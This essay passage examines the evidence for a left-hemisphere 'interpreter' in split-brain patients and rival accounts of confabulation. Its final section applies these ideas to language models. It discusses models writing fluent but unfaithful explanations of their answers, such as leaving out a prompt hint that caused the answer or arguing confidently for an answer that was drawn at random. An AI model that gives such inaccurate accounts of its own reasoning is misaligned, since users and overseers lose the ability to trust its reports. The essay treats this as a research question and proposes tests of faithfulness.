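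The researchers also found no remaining left-sided activity that they could attribute to an interpreter. They suggest that the interpreter might always be on, or that their method wasn't sensitive enough to detect it. With only ten people in the last comparison, the second explanation is quite possible. The first would make the claim very hard to test with a scanner, because subtracting one task from another can't reveal a system that is equally active in both.

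Parris and colleagues' study of magic tricks gives more support to the idea that the left hemisphere is better at explaining. They scanned people watching videos of tricks and videos that began the same way but ended either as expected or with an unrelated surprise. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was the only region more active for the tricks than for the other videos. The comparison with the surprising endings suggests that the region wasn't responding only to surprise. Parris and colleagues think the activity may reflect an attempt to explain the trick.

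It may also reflect another reaction to watching magic, such as noticing that what happened is impossible. Under Marinsek and colleagues' proposal, noticing such a conflict should involve the right hemisphere. They also report an imaging study by Fugelsang and Dunbar in which evidence that contradicted a theory produced left-hemisphere activity, but they question whether its design could isolate the response to that evidence.

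Generating hypotheses isn't clearly a left-hemisphere process in brain imaging studies either. Vartanian and Goel gave people anagrams with instructions that constrained the answer to different degrees. As Goel describes it, people might be asked to rearrange IKFEN into "knife", into a word for a kitchen utensil, or into any word. Activity in the right prefrontal cortex rose as the instructions became less constraining. Vartanian and Goel concluded that this region helps to generate hypotheses freely. Marinsek and colleagues suggest that it might instead have been monitoring the search or stopping unpromising attempts.

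Both readings fit the data, because people generate and check ideas almost at the same time and a scan can't easily separate the two. Marinsek and colleagues add that extra activity may only reflect extra effort. A region that is bad at a task could be more active than one that does it easily, so a scan alone can't show which hemisphere a person needs for explaining.

### A by-product of language

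Pointing tasks don't require speech, but the left hemisphere can still use language to solve them. Goel suggests that its skill at connecting causes, ideas and logical steps may come from language, because the structure of language already contains many of these connections. His example is learning that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. A pigeon takes about 1,600 trials to behave as though it knows this. People trained the same way take about 800, but most understand in one or two if someone states the relations.

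This shows that language can greatly help reasoning, but not that it is why J.W.'s and V.P.'s left hemispheres did better with the match and the log. Goel's suggestion is about the structure of language rather than vocabulary, so it could still be right even though the two patients' right hemispheres knew many words. Corballis notes that the right hemisphere seldom shows much evidence of grammar. So the left hemisphere may be better at explaining because it has language, even when nobody asks it to speak.

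Premise 4 would then be true, because explaining would take more than the ability to produce speech. Gazzaniga would still need to show that the additional ability comes from a system for explaining, rather than from reasoning that draws on language. Studies of brain damage haven't shown this. In one that Goel cites, patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex did badly on problems with a definite answer, while patients with damage to the right did badly on problems that didn't give enough information to settle the answer, such as whether Ben is taller than Carol when Ann is taller than both. This is a double dissociation between two kinds of reasoning, and neither group had lost the ability to explain while keeping the ability to reason.

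The experiments therefore support a "dedicated" interpreter only in the modest sense that some part of the left hemisphere is better than the right at working out certain causes and outcomes. Even this evidence comes mainly from two patients, and the controls for general reasoning are weak. The results with faces and moving objects suggest that not all such interpretation happens on the left. None of the experiments identifies a region that does little except explain, or a patient who lost only the ability to explain.

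None of the pointing tasks asked a hemisphere why the patient's own hand had just moved, as the question about the shovel did. Patients instead had to predict lights, remember scenes or work out what a match does to a log. Experimenters could flash a command to one hemisphere, let the other see the resulting action, and have this second hemisphere point to one of several pictures of possible causes or to a card meaning "don't know". They could then swap the hemispheres. If the left kept choosing false causes and the right kept choosing "don't know", on material that both understood equally well, that would be much better evidence for a left-hemisphere interpreter than anything P.S. said.

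## Rival accounts that need no special system

The left hemisphere could be better than the right at working out some causes without having a special system for explaining. Premise 5 of Gazzaniga's argument is that the left hemisphere has such a system, and premise 6 is that the same system works in everyone. A critic can accept all the experimental observations and still reject both premises if abilities people have for other purposes would produce the same false replies.

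At least five such proposals exist. They overlap, because some concern how a person arrives at a false reason and others concern why he offers one or fails to take it back.

### Reading one's own mind from the outside

People constantly work out what others believe, want and intend, using an ability that psychologists call mindreading. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people learn most of their own thoughts by turning this ability on themselves. They draw on what they can perceive of their situation and behaviour, along with mental images and silent speech. He thinks people interpret themselves in essentially the same way as they interpret others.

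On this account, P.S. saw a claw, saw himself choose a chicken and a shovel, and inferred what a person who did that must have been thinking. An onlooker who knew only about the claw and the two cards would probably have given the same explanation. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* (Hirstein, 2000) describes another patient, who laughed after a picture of a naked woman appeared to his right hemisphere alone. Asked why, he said, "That's a funny machine you've got there." An onlooker who saw him laugh in front of a projector might have guessed the same reason.

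Carruthers's account also explains why people are usually right about their reasons, since they usually have the relevant facts to go on.

The best-known evidence from undivided brains comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), who collected experiments on mistaken reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, observers who were given only a description of the situation offered much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. If people could find the causes of their choices by introspection, they should have given more accurate reasons than the observers did.

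In the stocking study, a shopper who praised the fabric may have been right about how it felt to her and wrong only about why the last pair felt best.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object to a different part of Carruthers's case. People usually identify their own thoughts more quickly and confidently than they identify other people's, which looks like evidence that they have some direct access to their own. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, rejects direct access to beliefs and intentions. He answers that confabulators also feel as though they are looking inward when they are only interpreting. Fiala and Nichols reply that nobody has asked confabulators whether it feels that way, and that many of them sound unsure.

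They give several examples. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people accepted more electric shock than usual because they blamed a pill for their symptoms. When the experimenter asked one participant why he had taken so much, his answer began, "Gee, I don't really know". The psychologist Thalia Wheatley told Fiala and Nichols that people who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion typically say at first that they don't know why. In a film of the split-brain patient Joe, his left hemisphere receives a picture of a hammer and his right a picture of a saw. He draws a saw with his left hand and tells Gazzaniga that he saw a hammer. When Gazzaniga asks why he drew the saw, Joe says, "I dunno."

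Joe's answer is also a problem for the interpreter account. A saw and a hammer are both tools, so a false reason would have been easy to find, but he didn't offer one. A system for explaining might still exist, but it evidently doesn't always produce an explanation.

Fiala and Nichols admit that their examples are anecdotes and that low confidence would not prove that people have direct access to their thoughts. Carruthers could also answer that people are more confident in some interpretations than in others. For example, a person may be sure why a friend left a party early but have no idea why a stranger did.

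Other philosophers take a middle position. According to Carruthers's summary in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but hold that at other times they know their thoughts without interpretation. The dispute hardly matters for P.S., because both sides can say that he misinterpreted himself, and neither needs a special interpreter system to explain how.

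Carruthers does, however, rely on a special system, a distinct mindreading faculty that a person could perhaps lose while keeping speech and other reasoning. This faculty would be "dedicated" in the strongest sense, but to minds rather than to explanation in general. A patient who lost it should be unable to say why she or her neighbour had slammed a door, yet still be able to say why the window broke. Losing Gazzaniga's interpreter should impair all three explanations, if the interpreter also does the reasoning about matches and logs that he credits to it.

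### A guess that nothing stops

Hirstein, also a philosopher, thinks that Gazzaniga's interpreter would explain how a patient comes up with a false answer, but not why the patient fails to notice that it is false. In 2005 he proposed a two-stage theory, which he restates in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 collection on confabulation. First, a source of knowledge fails, such as memory or the sense of one's own body. Then the brain's executive processes, which check and correct what memory and perception supply, fail to reject the resulting mistake. If only the source failed, the person would admit the problem, or make something up and soon realise it.

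On this account, P.S. made the sort of guess about the shovel that anyone might make, and nothing stopped him from believing it.

#### Lost memories

The best support for the second stage comes from memory disorders. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that usually follows years of heavy drinking, often describe events from the previous day that never happened, and may also recount events from long ago as if they were recent. Hirstein's example is a man who says he spent the previous day doing the office inventory, although he retired 20 years earlier. Patients with damage from an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, a tiny vessel near the front of the brain, give similar false accounts.

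Other amnesic patients have damage only further back in the brain, for instance in the hippocampus. They admit that they can't remember and show no tendency to confabulate. Hirstein's explanation is that their intact frontal lobes still let them check what comes to mind.

This comparison is more useful than any single split-brain reply, because both groups have gaps in memory and only one group fills them. If the interpreter filled every gap, both groups should confabulate. A defender of the interpreter would therefore have to add something like Hirstein's check, and with that check in place, ordinary guessing may explain the rest.

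#### Paralysed arms and blind eyes

Some patients with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it. This condition, called anosognosia, usually follows a stroke in the right hemisphere. A patient asked to touch her doctor's nose with her left hand might blame arthritis for not doing so, or claim that she has just touched it and even that she saw her hand reach it.

Hirstein recounts an experiment by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran that tested whether these patients mean what they say. They could earn $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. The patients who denied their paralysis always chose the shoe and failed, while those who acknowledged the same paralysis consistently chose the bulb. Choosing the shoe is much better evidence of sincerity than a prompt, unhedged reply, because an insincere patient would have given up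 $5 for nothing. Experimenters could likewise have let P.S. bet on his reason for choosing the shovel.

Patients with Anton's syndrome are at least partly blind but insist that they can see. Hirstein attributes this to damage at the back of the brain, which causes the blindness, and frontal damage, which keeps them from recognising it. People with undivided brains can also give false reasons for their actions. In one kind of case, a surgeon stimulates a patient's cortex and her arm moves. When asked why, she says she felt like stretching it, which is nearly what P.S. said about standing up.

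#### Could one disconnected interpreter explain them all?

In 2000, Hirstein suggested that in each of these disorders the left hemisphere has lost information that the right normally supplies. This explanation fits denial of paralysis fairly well, since the damaged area on the right normally represents the left side of the body. It fits Korsakoff's syndrome less well, because the damage is deep and on both sides. To apply it to Korsakoff's, Hirstein relied on scans that showed high activity in the right frontal lobe while people recalled events from their lives.

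Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, uses a similar idea to defend the interpreter. Scans show more activity on the left when healthy people make judgements about themselves, but patients who are unaware of their disabilities more often have damage on the right. To explain this, Daini suggests that the damage leaves the interpreter intact but cuts it off from what happens in the right hemisphere. On this account, a patient doesn't know she is paralysed because information about the paralysis never reaches the system that would make her aware of it. Daini says that the theory still needs validating.

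Daini's proposal has trouble with the patients whose hemispheres are most thoroughly disconnected. Hirstein writes that a split-brain patient with a key in his left hand will confidently call it a pen or a lighter, but the German patient T.J., in the same situation, insisted that she felt nothing. Since disconnection can lead to either response, something else must determine whether a patient makes up an answer or reports feeling nothing. Daini also has to explain why some stroke patients with paralysed left arms know about their paralysis, whereas Hirstein can say that these patients' checks survived.

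#### What may have failed in split-brain patients

The main objection to applying Hirstein's theory to P.S. is that cutting the callosum doesn't damage the frontal lobes, so it isn't obvious why a split-brain patient's checks should fail. Hirstein suggested in 2000 that the right hemisphere normally sends the left a feeling of confidence when it has the answer and doubt when it doesn't. After the operation, the doubt might no longer reach the left hemisphere. Or the confidence might still cross through deeper pathways without the information that justified it, so that the patient feels sure of an answer he doesn't have.

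He and his colleagues tested this with L.B. and A.A., two of the original California patients. The patient looked at the nose of an assistant sitting about four feet away. An experimenter on the patient's left chose one of about ten objects and held it either in the left half of the patient's view, where only the right hemisphere could see it, or behind the patient's head. The patient had to name it. To measure confabulation, the researchers divided the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and "don't knows". A patient who gave six wrong answers and four "don't knows" would score 0.6.

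The patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere could see the object. After each answer they rated their confidence from one to five, and the ratings were significantly lower when the object was behind their heads.

Hirstein's theory predicts this, but a vague cue could have had the same effect. L.B. could name digits on his left by counting until one stood out, so some information evidently reached his speech. A faint idea of the object's size or shape would have encouraged him to guess and made him more confident in his answer. A person asked to name something behind his head, by contrast, has an obvious reason to say he doesn't know. Holding up an empty hand on the left would have been a better control.

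Hirstein's definition of confabulation also makes the shovel reply harder to classify. He writes that a person confabulates if she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, although her thought is ill-grounded, she doesn't know that it is, and she should know. P.S. made a claim and seems to have been confident of it. But whether he should have known that his thought was ill-grounded depends on whether he noticed a flash on the left, which the experimenters didn't ask him.

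### Relief from an unpleasant mismatch

Gazzaniga and LeDoux's own early explanation, cognitive dissonance, also doesn't require an interpreter. On this account, P.S.'s story about the chicken shed relieved his discomfort at a choice he hadn't knowingly made.

LeDoux sees no conflict between dissonance and an interpreter, since dissonance could trigger the interpreter. But LeDoux and colleagues also mention a later proposal that interpreting depends on functions of the prefrontal cortex related to working memory, which holds information in mind briefly while a person uses it, as in mental arithmetic or following a recipe. If working memory also does the interpreting, premise 5 becomes much weaker.

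If dissonance is the cause, people should explain themselves more readily the more uncomfortable they are. A patient's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, might go up when his left hand acts unexpectedly and fall once he has given a reason. He should also need a reason less if he can blame his unease on something else, such as a pill said to make people jittery.

P.S. probably wasn't very uncomfortable, though. Pointing to a picture of a shovel is harmless, and he reportedly stayed calm about such things. When the California patients' left hands really annoyed them, they blamed the hand instead of inventing a motive. A defender could reply that blaming the hand also relieves discomfort, and that P.S. seemed calm because he had found a reason so quickly. Both are possible, but if every response counts as relief, we would need a separate measure of discomfort to test the theory, because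 what the patients said would fit it either way.

Experiments on dissonance also suggest that relief can occur without explanation. In one that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues found that dissonance changed how people reacted to electric shocks. According to Zimbardo, a typical participant asked about this would have said something like "I guess maybe you turned the shock down". This doubtful explanation would have come after the dissonance had already had its effect.

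### The answer that the question invited

P.S. may have taken the experimenter's "why?" as a request to justify his choices rather than to report what led to them. A teacher who asks a pupil why he wrote "12" usually wants him to show that 12 is correct, not to recount his thoughts. P.S. had just finished a picture-matching task, so he could easily have taken "why?" to mean "how do these go together?" If so, his answer was good and true, because a shovel is useful for cleaning out a chicken shed.

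We don't need a special system to explain why someone gives a correct answer to a slightly different question. P.S. also had a social reason to say something. Hirstein points out that a weather forecaster who always answered "I don't know" would soon lose his job, and that listeners often prefer a possibly wrong answer to none. Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza study a stronger form of this pressure in healthy people. Hirstein writes that in their technique, an experimenter prods someone to say something after she has admitted she doesn't remember, which can leave her with a false memory.

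The conversational account is easy to test by changing the question. If the experimenter asks, "What made your left hand pick that card? It's fine to say you don't know," patients should give false reasons much less often. If the experimenter asks how the cards go with what the patient saw, the chicken shed explanation should return. The other accounts give little reason to expect such a large effect from wording alone. The film of Joe fits the prediction, since he had drawn something freely and had no match to justify, and he said that he didn't know. But he and P.S. were different people, and one exchange with each can't show that the task caused the difference in their answers.

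The written commands are harder for this account to explain. When P.S. stood up, there were no pictures to match, and the experimenters asked why he had done it. His answer, "I needed to stretch," was a claim about a cause. Someone could reply that people often give a stock excuse for small actions without thinking about whether it is true. That would explain why P.S. said it, but not why he would believe it. If he didn't believe it, he wasn't confabulating, and Gazzaniga's argument would lose premise 3 as well as premise 5.

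### Reasons made up on request

The psychologist Nick Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, goes further than Carruthers. Carruthers thinks that people have beliefs and intentions and have to infer what they are. Chater denies that the mind contains stable beliefs and desires that anyone could look up or infer. In his view, people improvise reasons when asked for them, so P.S. did what everyone does. His case was unusual only because the experimenters had planted the real cause and could tell that his reason was wrong.

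#### The switched photographs

Chater's main evidence is a set of experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the first in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face of each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

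Participants noticed the switch immediately on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than about 26% even when later reports and suspicions are counted. On the other trials they explained a choice they hadn't made, and Chater says they did so as confidently as they explained their real choices. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that was missing from the face they had picked.

Similar results followed for other kinds of choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked 180 supermarket customers to choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the samples. The customers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed the meaning of statements on a moral questionnaire that people had just filled in. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one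 of the two reversed statements as their own view.

These experiments partly answer Fiala and Nichols, who asked for controlled studies of confidence. When people explain a preference they mistakenly think is theirs, they can sound as sure as when they explain a real one.

#### What the switch leaves open

The participants who praised the earrings first failed to notice that they were holding the wrong photograph, and then gave a reason that can't have caused their original choice. But once they believed that they had chosen that face, it was sensible to look at it and name something attractive, and they may really like earrings. Some participants may also have thought they were being asked what was good about the face in their hand, as in the conversational account.

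In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues changed the procedure. Before revealing the photograph, a trained interviewer helped some participants go back over the moment when they chose. They detected 80% of the switches, compared with about 20% for participants without this help. Critics of Chater take this to show that people can look inward successfully if someone helps them do it carefully.

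A participant who remembers the chosen face well will notice a different one, whether or not she knows why she chose it. The interview may therefore have improved her memory of the face without giving her access to the cause of her choice. The result still shows that much of the original effect depended on people answering quickly and without much thought about what they had just done.

Nisbett and Wilson also held a narrower view. A reader points out in a reply to Chater that they doubted people's accounts of why they act, but thought people could know what they were thinking or feeling "with near certainty". For example, a person can know that she prefers the face on the left but be wrong about why.

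If Chater is right, the reasons people give for their real choices should change from one occasion to the next about as much as the reasons they give for switched ones. The case of P.S. is a problem for him, because P.S. gave a false reason for choosing the shovel and, in the same sentence, correctly explained that he chose the chicken after seeing a claw. Chater can reply that someone who improvises from the right information will usually get the right answer. But then the quality of a reason depends on the information behind it, which is close to what Carruthers says.

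### An interpreter at work, or no need for one?

The stocking and switched-photograph studies supply part of what premise 6 was missing. They show that people who have had no surgery, brain damage or hypnosis also give sincere reasons that can't be correct, so P.S. was less unusual than he seems.

Premise 6 also requires that the same left-hemisphere system produces these reasons, and the experiments provide no evidence of that. Both hemispheres could see the photographs and the stockings. A supporter of the interpreter can say that it produced a reason for choosing whichever face the participant was holding. A critic can say that the participant looked at the face, assumed she had chosen it and described what she liked. Both would expect the same reply, so her reply gives little reason to prefer one account to the other.

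The critic's account is simpler because it needs only the abilities to see, remember, answer questions and guess at motives, which everybody agrees people have. The interpreter would be an additional mechanism. But simplicity is only a modest reason to reject the interpreter, because the brain may well use a specialised mechanism for a task that general abilities could also manage.

The accounts differ more in what they predict for other patients and other questions:

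| Account | How P.S. came to mention the chicken shed | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter (Gazzaniga) | A left-hemisphere system explained the choice | Damage can remove the ability to explain and spare speech, perception and reasoning |
| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | He read his own behaviour as an onlooker would | A patient who can't explain other people's actions can't explain her own, but can explain a broken window |
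| Failed checking (Hirstein) | He guessed, and nothing stopped the guess | Patients with the same gap in knowledge but working checks say "I don't know" |
| Dissonance (LeDoux and colleagues) | A reason relieved his discomfort | People explain less when they can blame their discomfort on something else |
| Conversation | He said how the pictures went together | A question plainly about causes, with permission not to know, removes most false reasons |
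| Improvisation (Chater) | He made up a reason when asked, as everyone does | Reasons for real choices change as much on repeated asking as reasons for switched ones |

Hirstein's prediction has the best support so far, from the amnesic patients who admit what they have forgotten. But that evidence concerns memories more than reasons for actions, and it doesn't rule out an interpreter that produces the guesses.

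The decisive case would still be a patient who speaks, perceives and reasons normally but can't give explanations. Hirstein, LeDoux and Chater give no reason to expect such a patient, and neither does the conversational account. Carruthers would expect one only if the difficulty were limited to explaining people's thoughts and actions. Finding such a patient would therefore be strong evidence for an interpreter, especially if another patient showed the opposite pattern.

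Nobody appears to have reported such a patient. Patients with the known confabulation disorders are closer to the reverse, since they offer explanations when they should admit ignorance.

Daini proposes that the interpreter lies in a network that includes the lower part of the left prefrontal cortex, the nearby insula and part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Strokes on the left side are common, so if damage there could remove only the ability to explain, doctors have had many chances to see it. The apparent lack of such cases counts somewhat against the interpreter, but they would be easy to miss. The same part of the frontal lobe is important for speech, so a stroke there could easily leave a patient unable to talk well enough for anyone to notice a separate problem with explaining. Doctors may also miss the problem in a patient who speaks well if they ask her to name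 objects and repeat sentences but never to give a reason. They could check in a few minutes by asking her why a glass breaks when it falls, why a neighbour might slam a door and why she has just stood up.

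## What would count as an interpreter in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. People often ask a model to explain its answers. The explanations are fluent and sometimes false, and several writers have compared them with the replies of split-brain patients.

Comparing a language model to a split-brain patient could mean that whatever writes the model's explanation has no access to what caused its answer, as P.S.'s left hemisphere had no access to the snow scene. It could also mean that the model contains a dedicated system for explaining. A false explanation doesn't establish either claim. The first claim depends on how information moves through the network. Researchers know those routes exactly because engineers designed them, but they know much less about what the numbers passed along them represent.

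### From question to answer to explanation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes the numbers. The list at a given layer and position is the model's internal state there.

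Part of each layer works on one position at a time. Another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes attention as computing a weighted sum over the text so far, with larger weights for the positions most relevant to the current step. Information never moves from a later position back to an earlier one.

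The network turns the top layer's state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, are set during training and don't change as the text is generated.

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question, the model answers "B", and the user asks why. The model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, one token at a time and with the same weights. At each step, attention can draw on the states at all earlier positions, including those that led to "B". Nothing in this process corresponds to the cut callosum, so in this respect the model is more like a person whose hemispheres are connected than like P.S.

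Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an example Šekrst (2026) discusses in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The model wrote "Austin", and the researchers traced this answer through an internal representation of Texas, although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. If someone then asked why, the model could read that representation at later positions and use it to write "because Dallas is in Texas".

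But the model could write the same sentence without using that internal state, since any text about American geography would suggest it. As Šekrst points out, an explanation can match the network's computation even if the network wrote it without access to that computation. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough to show access. The true half of P.S.'s reply is ambiguous in the same way. His left hemisphere had seen the claw, but an onlooker who saw it would also have said that the chicken went with it.

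The internal states behind an answer are still available while the model explains it. The software usually stores what attention needs from each earlier position. If it discards this, it can recompute the same numbers from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Šekrst also describes the states as transient, lasting only for the run of the network that produced them, which is misleading about what an explanation can draw on.

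### What the explanation can't draw on

One network does not have full access to itself, however. Write *h*(*i*, *l*) for the state at position *i* after layer *l*. In the standard design, layer *l* computes

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *F*ₗ(*h*(1, *l* − 1), …, *h*(*i*, *l* − 1)).

Each layer therefore receives only the output of the layer just below it, at the same position and earlier ones. Information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not down to lower layers.

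Suppose a model has 80 layers. If a representation of Texas forms at layer 20, layers 21 to 80 can read it at every later position, which leaves plenty of computation for turning it into words. If the choice of B forms only at layer 75, only layers 76 to 80 can read it at later positions. No later position can read the output of layer 80. The model uses that output to compute probabilities for the next token, and only the chosen token is fed back in.

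The model can partly overcome this limit by writing text. If the late layers lead it to write "I wasn't sure", those words become input to the first layer, and every layer can then use them. But the late layers must first put the information into words.

The network can't read its weights. They determine how each layer transforms the states, but no layer receives them as input. Suppose training has left a model with a slight tendency to choose whichever option comes second. This may raise the probability of B and leave some trace in the states, but the network has no way to look up the tendency or the training examples that produced it. The model may have learned from other texts that language models often have such biases. If it then mentioned the bias in an explanation, it would be like a person who says he is probably biased because he has read that most people are.

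### A random draw between B and C

Some answers have no reason behind them that the network could detect, because the software picks them at random. Suppose a model gives B a 55% chance and C a 45% chance. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks B if the number is below 0.55 and C otherwise. It draws 0.31, so the answer is B, but a draw of 0.80 would have made it C.

Every internal state before the draw would have been the same whether the draw gave B or C. Those states might contain considerations in favour of each option, and perhaps a slight lean towards B, but they can't contain a reason why this answer was B rather than C, because a random number from outside the network settled that. The states after the draw differ only because the text now includes the drawn answer.

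Suppose a language model gives answer B a probability of 55% and answer C a probability of 45%, then samples B. If the user asks "Why B?", the model can truthfully give the considerations that raised B to 55%. If the user asks "Why B rather than C?", a faithful explanation would be that B was slightly more likely and was picked by chance. An explanation that made B sound clearly better would be unfaithful, even if B were correct and every fact in the explanation were true. Over 1,000 repetitions, the model would answer B about 550 times and C about 450 times, and it might produce a confident argument for whichever answer it had just given.

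The random draw matters more when the probabilities are close. On average, a draw between 55% and 45% adds about 0.99 bits of information that no state contained beforehand, almost as much as a fair coin toss. At 99% and 1%, it adds only 0.08 bits. Users can set the software to pick the most probable token every time. It would then always pick B, and the slight lean towards B would fully explain the choice.

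P.S.'s choice of the shovel had a cause that his left hemisphere couldn't access. When a model picks at random between answers with similar probabilities, nothing in the network causes it to pick one over the other, so even perfect access to its internal states wouldn't let it explain the choice. Anyone testing a model's access to its reasons should therefore use answers that the model gives almost every time, or turn off random sampling.

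Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Chance can then determine an earlier step, such as whether the model writes "however" and goes on to find an objection. The reasoning may make C almost certain before the model answers. The model can then correctly cite that reasoning afterwards to explain its answer, but it still can't explain why it wrote "however".

### Four ways to ask a model why

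How closely a model's explanation resembles P.S.'s depends on what produced the answer and on what is still available when someone asks about it.

| Arrangement | What produced the answer | Is the cause still available? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model explains its own answer in the same conversation | The same network | Largely, except for the weights, the latest states and any random draw | A shopper who can see how the stockings are laid out |
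| The model explains a prefilled answer | Someone else | No, but earlier states may show that the answer was unlikely | A participant holding the wrong photograph |
| Someone deletes the text that caused the answer, then asks | The same network | No, if the software recomputes the states | P.S. explaining the shovel |
| A second model explains the first model's answer | A different network | Only if the cause is in the text | An onlooker explaining another person's choice |

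Suppose a chemistry question ends with the remark "A professor thinks the answer is B". The model answers B because of the remark, but in the same conversation it explains the answer using only chemistry. The explanation is unfaithful, even though the remark is still in the text and the states it influenced are still readable. P.S.'s case would be comparable only if his left hemisphere had seen the snow and still talked about the chicken shed.

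With a prefilled answer, someone else types "B" into the model's turn, and nothing in the text records that the answer came from them. But the network's state just before "B" still reflects what it would probably have written. If it gave C a 90% chance and B only 2%, the model may be able to use this mismatch at later positions as evidence that the answer came from elsewhere. Similarly, a participant who remembers the face she chose can notice a switched photograph. If the model would have answered B anyway, there is no mismatch. Its explanation might then be right about why it would have chosen B, even though it didn't choose B this time.

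Deleting the cause comes closer to the shovel trial, because the network itself produced the answer. The experimenter lets the model answer B, removes the professor's remark, and then asks why it chose B. The software must also recompute all the states from the edited text. Every position after the remark could draw on it, so the old states there may contain traces of it, much as a few spared fibres can keep the hemispheres in contact. A long answer might still echo the remark, but a single letter reveals very little about it. The experimenter can then be much surer that the model lacks information about the cause than anyone could be about P.S.

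An important difference from the shovel trial is that nothing in the model contains the remark after the deletion, whereas P.S.'s right hemisphere had seen the snow and could in principle have signalled that his answer was wrong. The model is therefore also like an amnesic patient, and some amnesic patients admit that they can't remember. But the model may have no sign that anything is missing, and in that case "B fits the chemistry" is a reasonable inference about its own choice. P.S. at least understood something about his surgery, so a fairer test would tell the model that someone may have deleted part of the conversation and check whether it then says it can't tell why it answered B.

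A second model receives the first model's text but none of its internal states. This resembles the separation in a divided brain, except that the second model has no reason to treat the answer as its own unless someone presents it that way. It can still identify the cause if the professor's remark is in the text, which makes a different model useful for comparison. If it can write the same explanation from the same text, the explanation is little evidence that the first model used its own states. An exact copy would not work for this comparison, because it would compute the same states from the same text and so have the same access as the original.

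An experimenter could combine these arrangements to rebuild the shovel trial almost completely. One model would read about snow and pick "shovel" from a list, and a second would read about a chicken's claw and pick "chicken". The experimenter would then put both picks into the second model's turn and ask it to explain them. A reply about cleaning out a chicken shed would be no better evidence of an interpreter than P.S.'s reply was.

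### Missing the cause or leaving it out

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the reasoning a model writes before its final answer as a reliable account of how it reached that answer. In an appendix, they suggest that models, like the left-hemisphere interpreter, may tell one sequential story about many processes that happen at once. They call this a "speculative analogy" and say they are not claiming that language models think like people.

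Barez and colleagues give 24 ÷ 3 as an example of parallel processing. A model might write out the steps of the division while the network simultaneously recalls the answer as a fact, finds it in the eight times table and calculates it. The text can follow only one of these routes. Barez and colleagues note that most of the evidence for parallel processing comes from smaller models, though they expect it to hold for larger ones.

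This argument gives a good reason to expect incomplete explanations, but P.S.'s explanation of the shovel was wrong. A person who says she took an umbrella because it was raining leaves out nearly everything her brain did, but she is still right. Barez and colleagues themselves hold that an explanation can be faithful without covering every internal computation, as long as it includes the important causes and relates them correctly. Parallel processing also happens in all four arrangements, so it can't be the reason an explanation should be less reliable after someone has deleted the cause.

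The timing also differs. P.S. explained the shovel after he had pointed to it, so his explanation can't have caused the choice. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, because the network takes it as input. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on hard problems the written steps are a necessary part of the computation. Their analogy works best when the answer is effectively fixed before the network starts writing reasons.

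Šekrst develops the comparison most fully. She considers theories on which consciousness depends partly on an inner story that doesn't fully match the processes beneath it. If those theories are right, she argues, training models to report their reasoning faithfully would remove a feature that might matter for consciousness. She does not claim that models are conscious.

In Šekrst's main example, a hint in the prompt causes the model's answer, but the written reasoning gives a clean derivation and never mentions the hint. She calls this structurally analogous to the right hemisphere acting and the left one narrating. But the hint stays in the prompt, like the professor's remark, so the model omits a cause it could still read. The analogy would be much closer if someone deleted the hint before asking for an explanation. Šekrst also writes that the patient does not say "I don't know", but Joe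 said almost exactly that when Gazzaniga asked him why he had drawn a saw.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the strongest claim about a model's lack of access to what produced its answers, though he does not mention split-brain patients. He argues that an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", like any other output. To explain an answer properly, he says, the model would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal states that produced it. He thinks it makes no difference whether the user asks for the answer and explanation in one prompt or two.

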